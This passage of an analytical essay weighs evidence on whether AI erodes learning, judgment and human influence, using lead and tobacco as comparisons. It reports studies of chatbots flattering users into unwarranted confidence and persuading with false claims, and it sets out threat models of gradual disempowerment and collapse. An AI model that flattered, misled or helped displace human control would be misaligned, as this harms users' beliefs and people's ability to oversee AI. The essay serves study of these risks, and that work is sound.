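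Comparisons over time can mislead too. Average scores on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade in the United States for much of the 20th century, probably because of better schooling and health, among other things, though test makers periodically reset the average to 100. A loss of six points to lead would have canceled about 20 years of that rise. Since scores still went up, nobody looking at them would have thought anything was wrong. To detect the harm, they would have needed to know how much faster scores would have risen without lead.

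### From a tiny dose to a large total

Researchers can usually measure harm only at fairly high doses, so they have to make assumptions about low ones. Under a threshold model, doses below a certain level do no harm, which was Kehoe's position on lead. Under a linear no-threshold model, harm is proportional to dose down to zero, so a thousandth of the dose does a thousandth of the harm.

Lead seems to do more harm per microgram at low levels than at higher ones. A pooled analysis of more than 1,300 children in seven studies, which Bellinger used, found a loss of about five IQ points over the first 10 micrograms per deciliter of blood lead and only about two over the next 10. If that is right, a child gains less when her blood lead falls from 20 to 10 than when it falls from 10 to almost nothing, and a country that stops at 10 gets the smaller part of the benefit.

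The estimated total can depend heavily on the choice of model. Bellinger estimated that children lose about 285,000 IQ points in total to methylmercury, which they absorb before birth from the fish their mothers eat, if it harms only the children of the most exposed tenth of women. The estimate was 1.9 million if harm rises with exposure at the same rate for everyone.

Bellinger's total for lead is open to the same doubt. The pooled analysis covered blood levels from 2.4 micrograms upward, but three-quarters of American children in 2005 and 2006 had less than 2.1, so the nearly half of the 23 million lost points that comes from these children is an extrapolation. If lead did nothing below 2.4 micrograms, the total would shrink to about a fifth, nearly all of it among the most exposed tenth, and the prevention paradox would no longer apply to those children. Nobody has found such a threshold,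 though. The estimate for people born around 1970 is better supported, because their blood lead was well inside the range studied.

Since the 1950s, American and international radiation rules have relied on the no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose adds some risk of cancer. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to drop that assumption in 2021, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reconsider the assumption and adopt fixed limits within 18 months. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* explains that the order came without new evidence about cancer and was part of a plan to quadruple nuclear power. Bogen concludes that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions." This also applies to the no-threshold model, which regulators chose as a default out of caution.

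Multiplying a tiny effect by billions of people can suggest a harm that does not exist. Radiation experts commonly assume a fatal cancer risk of about 5 percent per sievert, a unit of radiation dose. Suppose every person on Earth receives an extra millionth of a sievert, less than they get from natural sources in a few hours. Eight billion such doses total 8,000 sieverts, which gives 400 deaths. Nobody could ever confirm or refute that number, because it assumes that risk stays proportional to dose at doses far too small to study. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, recommends against calculating deaths this way.

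Multiplying by a large population also magnifies a study's errors. Suppose an everyday product has no effect on intelligence, but researchers who fail to remove all the confounding report a loss of 0.1 IQ points. Ruling out an effect that small would take about 360,000 people in each group. Across eight billion people, the false loss would total 800 million IQ points, nearly as many as Americans lost to lead. An estimate that multiplies a small effect measured in AI users by the number of users could be wrong in the same way.

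The case for lead is stronger than this imaginary one because it does not depend on a single multiplication. Researchers found lower scores in several countries, at doses that ordinary children received, and the average loss in the worst years was several points rather than a fraction of one. Blood lead also fell when leaded gasoline sales fell, in countries that made the change at different times, which would be unlikely if gasoline had not been the source.

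### The Harmless Torturers

If one driver's exhaust did no noticeable harm to any child, it is not obvious that the driver did anything wrong. The British philosopher Derek Parfit described a simplified version of this problem in his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers, each with their own victim, press a button a thousand times. No single press makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end he is in agony. The torturers then switch to pressing once for each of the thousand victims. Every victim suffers as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

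Parfit thought the torturers clearly still act wrongly, and the difficulty was explaining why. He suggested that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He also suggested that a pain can become slightly worse without the sufferer being able to tell, in which case each torturer does a little harm to a thousand people.

Shelly Kagan, an American philosopher, argued in 2011 that this was less puzzling than Parfit supposed. If we asked a victim how he felt after every press, his answer would have to change at some point between "fine" and "agony," so at least one press must make a noticeable difference. A torturer who does not know which press it is takes a small chance of doing a large harm, which is reason enough not to press.

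Julia Nefsky replied the same year that this does not follow. Removing grains one at a time from a heap of sand eventually leaves no heap, but no single grain's removal need have made the difference. In the same way, a victim might change his answer at some press even though that press did not change how he felt. She later argued that an act can help bring about a result without making a difference to it, and that this can be a reason for or against doing it.

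Lung cancer fits Kagan's account. A tumor is not a matter of degree in the way that pain is, and each cigarette carries a small chance of a large harm, with one chance in 3 or 4 million of causing a death. Lead looks more like Parfit's case, since each gram seems only to lower many children's scores slightly. But lead is easier in one respect, because a child's brain can be slightly worse off whether or not anybody notices, whereas philosophers can doubt whether a pain has got worse if nobody can feel the difference. So we can't conclude that the harm from lead is zero just because it is too small to notice.

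The puzzle also applies more to drivers and smokers than to the companies. By Jha's average, a shop that sells 100 packs of 20 a day sells enough cigarettes to kill one person about every 16 months, and a large manufacturer sells that number many times a day. The makers of the lead additive supplied nearly all of it for decades, so they could not have called their contribution imperceptible.

### What a court asks for

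In American lawsuits over toxic substances, a plaintiff generally has to prove both general causation, meaning that the substance can cause the kind of injury in question, and specific causation, meaning that it caused this plaintiff's injury. The usual standard for specific causation is "more likely than not." Large studies are good at proving general causation, but they provide only averages as evidence of specific causation.

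Many courts use relative risk to link an effect on a population to harm in one person. As with smoking and lung cancer, the share of cases that an exposure causes is (R − 1)/R, which passes one half when the relative risk R passes 2. A fall of five points in average IQ multiplies the number of people below 70 by 2.1, which makes the share 52 percent. A child who scored 68 could argue that lead was probably the reason she was below 70. After a fall of three points, the multiple is 1.6 and the share is 37 percent, so no child could show by this method that lead was probably the reason. A modest difference in the dose could therefore take a company's liability from nothing to full compensation.

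The method also depends on treating a group's average as a fact about one person. Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* asks whether an individual's risk is an independent quantity like blood pressure. A doctor can measure a patient's blood pressure directly, but can calculate her risk only by choosing which other people to compare her with. In Marmot's example of British civil servants, age, smoking and job grade together explained only 7 percent of the variation in who died of lung cancer, even though almost everyone who died of it had smoked.

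Courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement of specific causation when it would leave obvious victims with nothing. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court heard claims from women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy. The women could not tell which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover damages from the makers in proportion to each company's market share. In 2002 Britain's House of Lords allowed mesothelioma patients who had worked for several employers to sue any of them that had wrongfully exposed them to asbestos, without proving whose fibers had started the cancer. Wisconsin's Supreme Court applied a similar idea to the makers of lead pigment in 2005. In all three cases the plaintiff had a diagnosable injury, and the uncertainty was mainly about whose product or workplace had caused it.

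Legislatures can go further and presume the cause. In 1990 Congress set up a fund for people who had lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada and later developed certain cancers, and claimants did not have to prove that fallout was responsible. But this approach depends on a list of diseases, so it would not cover a man who scores 100 on an IQ test when he would otherwise have scored 105.

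## Is AI weakening knowledge and judgment in this way?

AI is probably weakening the learning of students who have it do their homework, but nobody has shown a decline in knowledge or judgment across a whole population. Such a decline could happen in three ways. People may rely on AI for work that used to teach them something, chatbots may flatter or persuade them into less accurate beliefs, and shared information may become more uniform or less reliable. Researchers have run good experiments on all three since 2025. The most evidence is on learning, and much of it conflicts.

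### Homework and exams

The longest study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), used up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county. Reported AI use there rose from almost nothing in 2022 to about 80 percent in June 2025. Because students started at different times, the economists could compare the change in each student's scores after they started using AI to the change over the same months among students who never started.

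Six months after students began using AI, their homework scores were 18 percent higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Scores on the high school and college entrance exams fell by 24 and 18 percent, though the full loss took about two years to appear. The monthly exams cover recent lessons, while the entrance exams test what students have learned over years, so an experiment that lasts an afternoon could miss much of the harm.

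The monthly loss equals 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 8th percentile. This figure is inflated because averaging across subjects narrows the spread of scores. Within single subjects, the loss is about half as large. That is still very large for education research, where the typical program changes test scores by about 0.1 standard deviations.

This large estimate depends on the assumption that students who took up AI would otherwise have kept pace with those who never did. But some students may start using AI because they are losing interest in school, and some of the effects of boredom would then be attributed to AI. The students also reported their own starting dates, although teachers had told them to look up when they registered for the apps. The Decoder reports that students who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5 percent and those who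 used it for five hours or more lost 30 percent. A real effect would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if less motivated students used AI the most.

The losses were concentrated among the 81 percent of AI users who finished their homework faster than even the quickest non-users and still scored well on it, which suggests they were outsourcing it. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam results. The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to about 16 percent in June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers were adapting.

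### Why the experiments disagree

Randomized trials avoid the problem that people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarizes a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high school students. GPT-4 raised students' scores on math practice by 48 percent but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17 percent. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss.

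Even fifteen minutes of AI help can measurably reduce how well people work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people; two of the trials used fraction problems. Half the participants had a chatbot that already knew the answers, and the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. In the first trial, the chatbot group solved 57 percent of those problems and the others solved 74 percent. That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded people who did badly during practice, which removed weak students mainly from the group without a chatbot. A second trial fixed this and found 71 percent against 77 percent, a loss of 0.2 standard deviations. The chatbot group also skipped more problems, but in the second trial that difference could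 easily have been chance.

These people may not have lost any skill. They had about ten minutes less practice than the others, and they had just lost a tool they expected to keep. Either could explain a small gap, and neither shows what happens after years of use.

Other trials found benefits. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI for this scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterward, which they took without AI, and 0.21 higher a week later, though the second result was only borderline significant. More students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, which may explain about a fifth of the early gain. Nobody broke them in the second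 session.

Time may explain the difference between these results. The Middlebury students had a fixed session and nearly all of them used all of it, so AI could not shorten their work. They spent more of the session reading and less of it writing. The Chinese students could stop as soon as the homework was done. Contractor and Reyes also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Most students had asked it to explain things, and their advantage on the test largely lasted. The few who had it write for them submitted much better essays in the first session, but their advantage was gone a week later. Because these students chose how to use AI, the comparison doesn't prove that their way of using it caused the difference. But in four of six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners toward doing more of the thinking themselves, later scores rose by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations.

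Designing an AI tutor to support learning does not guarantee better results, however. At the University of Maryland, 15 of 30 instructors, chosen at random, added an AI tutor to their courses for a semester. The tutor drew on course materials, and instructors could set it to coach students instead of answering them. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, found that grades in sections with the tutor were 0.37 standard deviations lower than in other sections of the same course. Students with the tutor also participated much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes. Across all 2,379 students, the loss in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and with only 30 instructors, the results depend a lot on who those instructors happened to be.

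The lead researcher, Jing Liu, also studied an AI math tutor that schools in Arizona offered to 6,000 middle schoolers. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that students who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less. The students who used it more may simply have been keener on math.

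| Who used AI | For how long | Effect on later scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese students, by choice | Six months or more | −1.4 on monthly exams |
| Maryland undergraduates with a course tutor | One semester | −0.37 on final grades |
| Adults practicing fractions online | About 15 minutes | −0.20 on three problems (second trial) |
| Middlebury undergraduates writing an essay | 35 minutes | +0.21 a week later |
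| Arizona middle schoolers with a math tutor | One school year | +0.11, possibly not caused by the tutor |
| Learners in 14 other experiments, on average | Varied | +0.19 |

Reviewers disagree about how to sum up the evidence on AI and learning. On November 13, Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*, reported on a research review that found most AI tools do not help students learn. Three days later the Harvard economist David Deming, who had been pessimistic in January, wrote in *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026) that 75 studies had made him more hopeful. He counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. The 14 studies whose researchers had definitely registered their plans in advance split in about the same proportions, so unpublished failures probably don't explain the result.

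But it is quite possible that AI helps in most experiments and still harms most students. Many of the positive studies test tools designed for teaching. Deming thinks the usual classroom approach, in which teachers either accept AI without guidance or ban it without enforcement, is the worst one. Strömberg and colleagues studied something closer to that approach.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested its effects on 1,604 people in two experiments. In one, people read a made-up quarrel and then a reply that either took their side or agreed with what most people thought. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who got sycophantic replies were less inclined to make amends.

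Flattery can also distort beliefs about facts. If a chatbot picks examples because they fit what the user already thinks, each one looks like new evidence for that view. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that such answers made people more confident in their hypotheses without bringing them closer to the truth.

Users may not complain when a chatbot flatters them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly flattering one 4.47. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings would therefore have a reason to make it flatter them. But people did not spend longer talking to the flattering chatbot, and they rated the ordinary version about as highly as the flattering ones, so extreme flattery would gain the company little.

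All of these experiments measured people during or soon after a short exchange. Li and colleagues suggest how the effect might build up over months. A chatbot with memory can learn which explanations a user accepts and offer more of them, and the user's next question then partly reflects the chatbot's last answer. They present this as a hypothesis and note that a useful assistant may also make someone more confident for good reasons.

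### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is better, because researchers have followed people for months. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In most of them, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it in writing with an AI or a person who was trying to persuade them. AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, professional canvassers and champion debaters, including debaters who had practiced against it.

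The AI won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. True and false claims were about equally persuasive. People could hardly tell them apart, since the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up.

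Most of the effect wore off. Among the people whom the researchers questioned again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points out of 100 to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. An earlier British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 percent of AI's effect remained after one month.

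This matters for the comparison with lead, which stays in the bones for decades. Suppose one conversation moves an opinion by 10 points and 40 percent of any shift survives each month. If the shifts simply add up, someone who has such a conversation every month will level off at:

10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points

After the conversations stop, the opinion drifts back. The real decay seems to slow after the first month, so a little of the change may last longer than this model implies. The more important question is how often people will talk with an AI that is trying to change their minds. In the experiments, the researchers told the AI to persuade people and paid the participants.

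Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 percent on average, and that the reduction was just as large two months later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders and others made far less accurate ones, so the effect on public knowledge depends heavily on which model people talk to and what its operator wants.

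### A small share of 800 million people

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which can involve fixed false beliefs that a flattering chatbot might reinforce. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so the totals are:

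0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people

0.0007 × 800 million = 560,000 people

At the 900 million weekly users that Contractor and Reyes cite for 2026, the first figure would be 1.35 million.

With this many people in trouble, the quality of the chatbot's replies matters, but the numbers do not show that ChatGPT caused the trouble. About 5 percent of American adults say they have seriously thought about suicide in the past year. If each of them had such thoughts in only two weeks of the year, about 0.2 percent of adults would have them in an average week, which is close to OpenAI's rate. The two figures measure different things in different populations, but the comparison shows that a rate like OpenAI's could appear even if ChatGPT had no effect.

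The same total is consistent with harm or with benefit. If using ChatGPT raised the rate by a tenth, it would account for about 109,000 of the 1.2 million people. If it lowered the rate by a tenth, about 133,000 more people would have been in crisis without it. Only a comparison with similar people who do not use ChatGPT, or with the same people before they started, could show which is true.

Rare conditions are also easy to overcount. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000, about two-thirds of the 0.15 percent would be mistakes. OpenAI could also have missed people who hid their distress or talked to a different chatbot.

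### Sameness and error

AI could damage shared knowledge even if it made every individual's work better. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews the evidence that AI makes writing more alike. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, writers with access to AI-generated ideas produced better stories, but the stories were more similar to one another. Another study of 880,000 texts found that AI left the core content the same but made the writing more uniform and less complex.

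Something similar may be happening in science. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research in which scientists who used AI published more and received three to five times as many citations, while science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. Each scientist gains by using AI, so they have little reason to stop. However, scientists who adopt AI may already have been more productive, and they may work mostly in fields with plenty of data.

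This would differ from a population shift, because the average can improve while the spread shrinks. If the spread of some quality fell by a tenth and the average stayed the same, the share of people more than two of the original standard deviations above the average would drop from 2.3 percent to 1.3 percent. A narrower spread would be welcome if it removed the worst essays, but might not be if it removed the strangest theories.

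Using AI does not always make people's work more alike. Essays by Middlebury students who used AI were no more alike than the other students' essays, though graders rated the AI-assisted essays higher. Contractor and Reyes suggest this is because their essay questions allowed many good answers, whereas people who brainstorm with AI tend to converge on the ideas it proposes.

The evidence on accuracy is also mixed. In a study that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, most often with sources, and major inaccuracies in 20 percent.

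Newer tests are hard to compare with that one because they use different questions. In August 2026 the radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, though *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo 2026) reports that the AI summaries above search results did worse. In the same week the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) found several models repeating false claims about fake images and wars, in some cases after Full Fact had published corrections.

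A 20 percent error rate does not by itself show that knowledge is getting worse, because people also got false information from the sources they used before. The baseline is the error rate of what they would have read instead, and search engines did worse than AI in the one test that compared the two.

### How the evidence compares with lead and tobacco

The evidence against AI is much weaker than the evidence against lead was by the 1980s or against cigarettes by the 1960s. One reason is that most AI experiments last less than a day, whereas Doll and Hill followed British doctors for 50 years. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) searched more than 800 papers on AI in schools and found 20 with strong evidence about cause, mostly on short-term results. Stanford SCALE's November 2026 update of the review counted 52 such papers.

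AI use also leaves no record in the body, whereas lead leaves one in teeth. The nearest equivalent in the Chinese study was the date a student registered for an app. Companies' chat logs could be a far better record of exposure than anyone ever had for lead, but the companies hold them.

AI products also change quickly, unlike lead. The Middlebury and Maryland trials both tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced several times. A newer model might explain things better, or might do more of a student's homework correctly. Even the same product can vary from day to day, as the title of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* suggests.

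The biggest difference from lead is that careful trials of AI find gains and losses of similar size, depending on how people use it, whereas the results for lead pointed the same way. AI could still harm students who outsource their homework to it.

AI already resembles lead and tobacco in that unexposed people can be hard to find for comparison. In the Chinese county, only about a fifth of students had never used AI by June 2025, and they may be unusual in other ways. Researchers studying lung cancer in 1950 had the same trouble finding men who had never smoked.

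### Can people notice that their judgment is getting worse?

This harm might seem to differ in kind from the others because it damages people's ability to detect it. Asbestos scarred workers' lungs but did not impair the eyesight of the doctors who read their X-rays. If AI weakens judgment, it may also weaken the judgment of the teachers, scientists and journalists who ought to warn people about the problem, which would then become harder to see as it got worse.

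Some evidence supports this. In the Chinese schools, homework scores went up while learning went down, so a teacher who saw only the homework would have missed the decline. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar gap in an experiment with logic puzzles, where people did better with AI than they later did on their own. Flattered users became more confident without becoming more accurate, and Hackenburg's participants could not tell which claims were false. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people checked facts better with AI's help, but over several weeks became less accurate at judging new claims straight after using it.

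Other studies found no such decline. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had AI's help with a board game played better with it, and when they played without it they did about as well as everyone else. The Middlebury students who had used AI guessed its effect on their test scores fairly accurately, while the students without AI overestimated how much it would have helped.

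The argument would also imply that lead's harms could not be discovered, because lead damages the brain too. Yet Patterson and Needleman identified the problem in a country where nearly everyone had absorbed lead since childhood. To do so, they needed an instrument that worked whether or not anyone felt ill, and people with less exposure for comparison.

Closed-book exams can detect this erosion, and they revealed the losses in China. Because people take them without AI, and the results don't depend on how people rate their own abilities, erosion would have to go very far before nobody could detect it. The greater danger is probably that people will stop giving such tests because work done with AI looks so good. That would repeat the situation after 1926, when there was hardly any independent measurement of lead.

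AI may also make this kind of harm easier to detect, because it can read far more conversations than any research team could. Contractor and Reyes had a language model check their assistant's sorting of students' chats. The two agreed in 82 percent of cases on whether a student had used AI as a helper, and in 87 percent on whether the student had used it to do the work. A chatbot can also improve a person's beliefs, at least for a while, by correcting propaganda or talking them out of a conspiracy theory.

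This reply is strongest when somebody can check the AI against an independent source. Researchers could trust the language model's sorting because a person had already done it by hand. If a chatbot repeats a false claim and a fact-checker relies on the same chatbot, the mistake will go unnoticed. Patterson's predecessors similarly missed the contamination in their samples because their laboratories were contaminated too.

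## Does gradual disempowerment by AI resemble these harms?

Gradual disempowerment by AI is the possibility that people lose influence over their society, even if their judgment stays as good as ever. Companies might stop needing their work and governments their taxes, until their votes and purchases had very little effect. This resembles lead and CFCs in one important way, because many people would each gain from something that harms everyone. But lead did its damage dose by dose, whereas each loss of influence to AI might make the next one easier. A few early findings fit the idea, but none comes close to confirming it.

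### Why institutions serve people

The argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, though imperfectly and not automatically.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
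3. If AI does that work, institutions will need people less, and deliberate control will weaken too. A strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers with software.
4. Institutions already profit from some things that hurt people, and AI could pursue those profits more effectively.
5. Institutions influence one another, so trouble in one spreads to the rest.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves.

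Workers have received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Companies sell things to people because people have money, and most people get that money by working. If AI did the work, the money would go elsewhere. A cautious company that had managers check every decision would lose business to a rival that let AI decide.

Governments built schools and extended rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lived on taxes from AI to today's "rentier states," which live on oil money and have less need to listen to their citizens. Soldiers have sometimes refused orders to break up protests, which automated security forces would never do. Ideologies that ruined their followers have usually died out with them, but that limit would disappear if AI could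 write, spread and refine ideas without human believers.

Changes in each of these areas would then speed up the others. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which wins them friendlier laws and larger profits. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which used its wealth to influence both legislation and public attitudes. An obvious remedy, taxing AI to pay everyone an income, could also backfire, because people would rely on the government for money while it no longer depended on them.

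No AI system has to want power for this to happen. Each one could do exactly what its operator asked.

The second step seems the most doubtful, because institutions often treat people well without needing their labor. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet democracies pay them pensions, largely because they vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remains one. These cases suggest that laws and elections can protect people who have little economic leverage. But nobody has seen what happens when a state needs almost none of its people. Norway's government still relies on its citizens to staff its ministries and police, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day.

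### Collapse after a trigger

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis also involves gradual change, but it ends in sudden collapse. AI causes many moderate harms that weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived brings it down. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake images and tailored propaganda have destroyed trust, and household devices give hackers a way in. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people do not believe official announcements, and governments, too busy with their own crises to cooperate, drift into war.

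The two accounts would look very different to someone living through them. In Kasirzadeh's, life becomes visibly less stable until an acute disaster occurs. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy could boom and crime could fall while people's influence shrank, and there might never be a sudden breakdown. Kasirzadeh's account also covers many kinds of damage, whereas theirs is about the loss of human control.

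Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative path to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. The ozone hole is perhaps a closer match among the four cases. Chlorine built up for years with little visible effect, until clouds in the Antarctic spring helped it cause a sudden loss of ozone that no model had predicted.

One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that earlier societies were less tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a collapse could spread worldwide, but not why people could never rebuild. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the hypothesis gives people a reason to start monitoring them. That is true, but the hypothesis predicts very little until somebody identifies the thresholds.

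### How well do the features match?

| Feature | The four technologies | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Decades for asbestos and smoking, because of how disease develops | Unknown; depends on how fast institutions stop needing people |
| Private benefit, shared cost | Strong for lead and CFCs; smokers bore most of their own harm | Strong |
| Many contributors | Millions of users, often few producers | Millions of users, few producers of the largest systems |
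| Organized resistance | Producers fought regulation; most victims did not know they were victims | Producers lobby; some workers have already organized |
| Measurability | Lead in teeth, fibers in lungs, chlorine in the air | No agreed unit |
| What it damages | Bodies and the ozone layer | People's control over decisions |
| How the harm grows | Mostly with the total dose | Each loss may cause further losses |

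The latency of these harms has only a loose parallel in gradual disempowerment. An asbestos worker could feel well when his lungs were already damaged. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it can do every task. Workers in the early years of this transition would have no hidden injury for a doctor to find, and their rising pay would look like evidence that AI was good for them.

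The resemblance is much closer in who benefits and who is harmed. Refiners saved money by using lead, which harmed children in every neighborhood. A company that replaces a worker with software likewise keeps the savings, while society loses wages, tax revenue and bargaining power. Competition makes gradual disempowerment harder to stop, because a country that kept people in charge of its army or its factories might fall behind one that did not.

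In the four histories, resistance to regulation came mainly from producers, and AI companies have the same incentive to oppose rules that would reduce their profits. But people also resist technologies, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave this out. Children poisoned by exhaust did not know there was anything to protest, but English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than the textile workers were.

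Resistance can still fail, as it did for the machine breakers. Jedlička also expects some people to support AI because their jobs depend on it, much as tobacco farmers and factory workers had reason to side with cigarette makers.

Gradual disempowerment differs most from these harms in how hard it is to measure. Patterson could find lead in ice, but human influence can't be sampled directly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might lose control so subtly that nobody notices until they have already ceded authority, and notes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal definition even for military systems. Kulveit and colleagues propose indirect measures, such as the share of GDP that AI produces and the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes.

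Economists at least have a baseline in a century of figures on workers' share of income, a far longer record than anyone had of lead in children's blood. But income is only a rough guide to control, since a manager who approves every recommendation from an AI system without reading it still draws a salary.

### Adding up and feeding back

Gradual disempowerment works mainly through feedback, so a small early effect is less reassuring than it would be for the four earlier harms. In those histories, the feedback was mostly political, as profits from a product paid for the campaign to keep selling it. The harm itself usually didn't feed back in this way. Lead in a child's blood, for example, did not make it easier for more lead to get in. Nicotine is a partial exception, since each cigarette makes the next more likely.

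Suppose people start with 100 points of influence and AI takes one point in the first year. If each year's loss is larger than the last by a fraction g, the total after n years is:

total = ((1 + g)ⁿ − 1) / g

The table uses invented numbers to compare a constant loss, such as the harm from a steady dose of poison, with losses that grow or shrink by 10 percent a year.

| Time | Same loss every year | Loss grows 10% a year | Loss shrinks 10% a year |
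|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 years | 10 | 16 | 7 |
| 25 years | 25 | 98 | 9 |

After five years, the total losses in the three cases are too close to distinguish with rough data. After 25 years, people have lost almost everything in one case and less than a tenth in another. Someone who measured a small early loss would therefore know little about the outcome without knowing whether the losses were speeding up.

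Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group consider only feedback that makes things worse. Laws, strikes and changing opinions could shrink each year's loss, and countries with different institutions could go different ways. This is a fair criticism of how confident the scenarios sound. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss whether governments, markets and culture could keep one another in check, and they give good reasons why this might fail, but those reasons don't show that it will.

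### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of disempowerment so far, looks at individuals. It analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered by that loss. Researchers can't tell a person's true values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, for example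 whether Claude had confirmed a delusion or made someone's moral decisions.

To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from "none" to "severe."

| Finding | Rate |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality | 0.076% of conversations, or 1 in about 1,300 |
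| User shows signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| User appears to have adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| User appears to have acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

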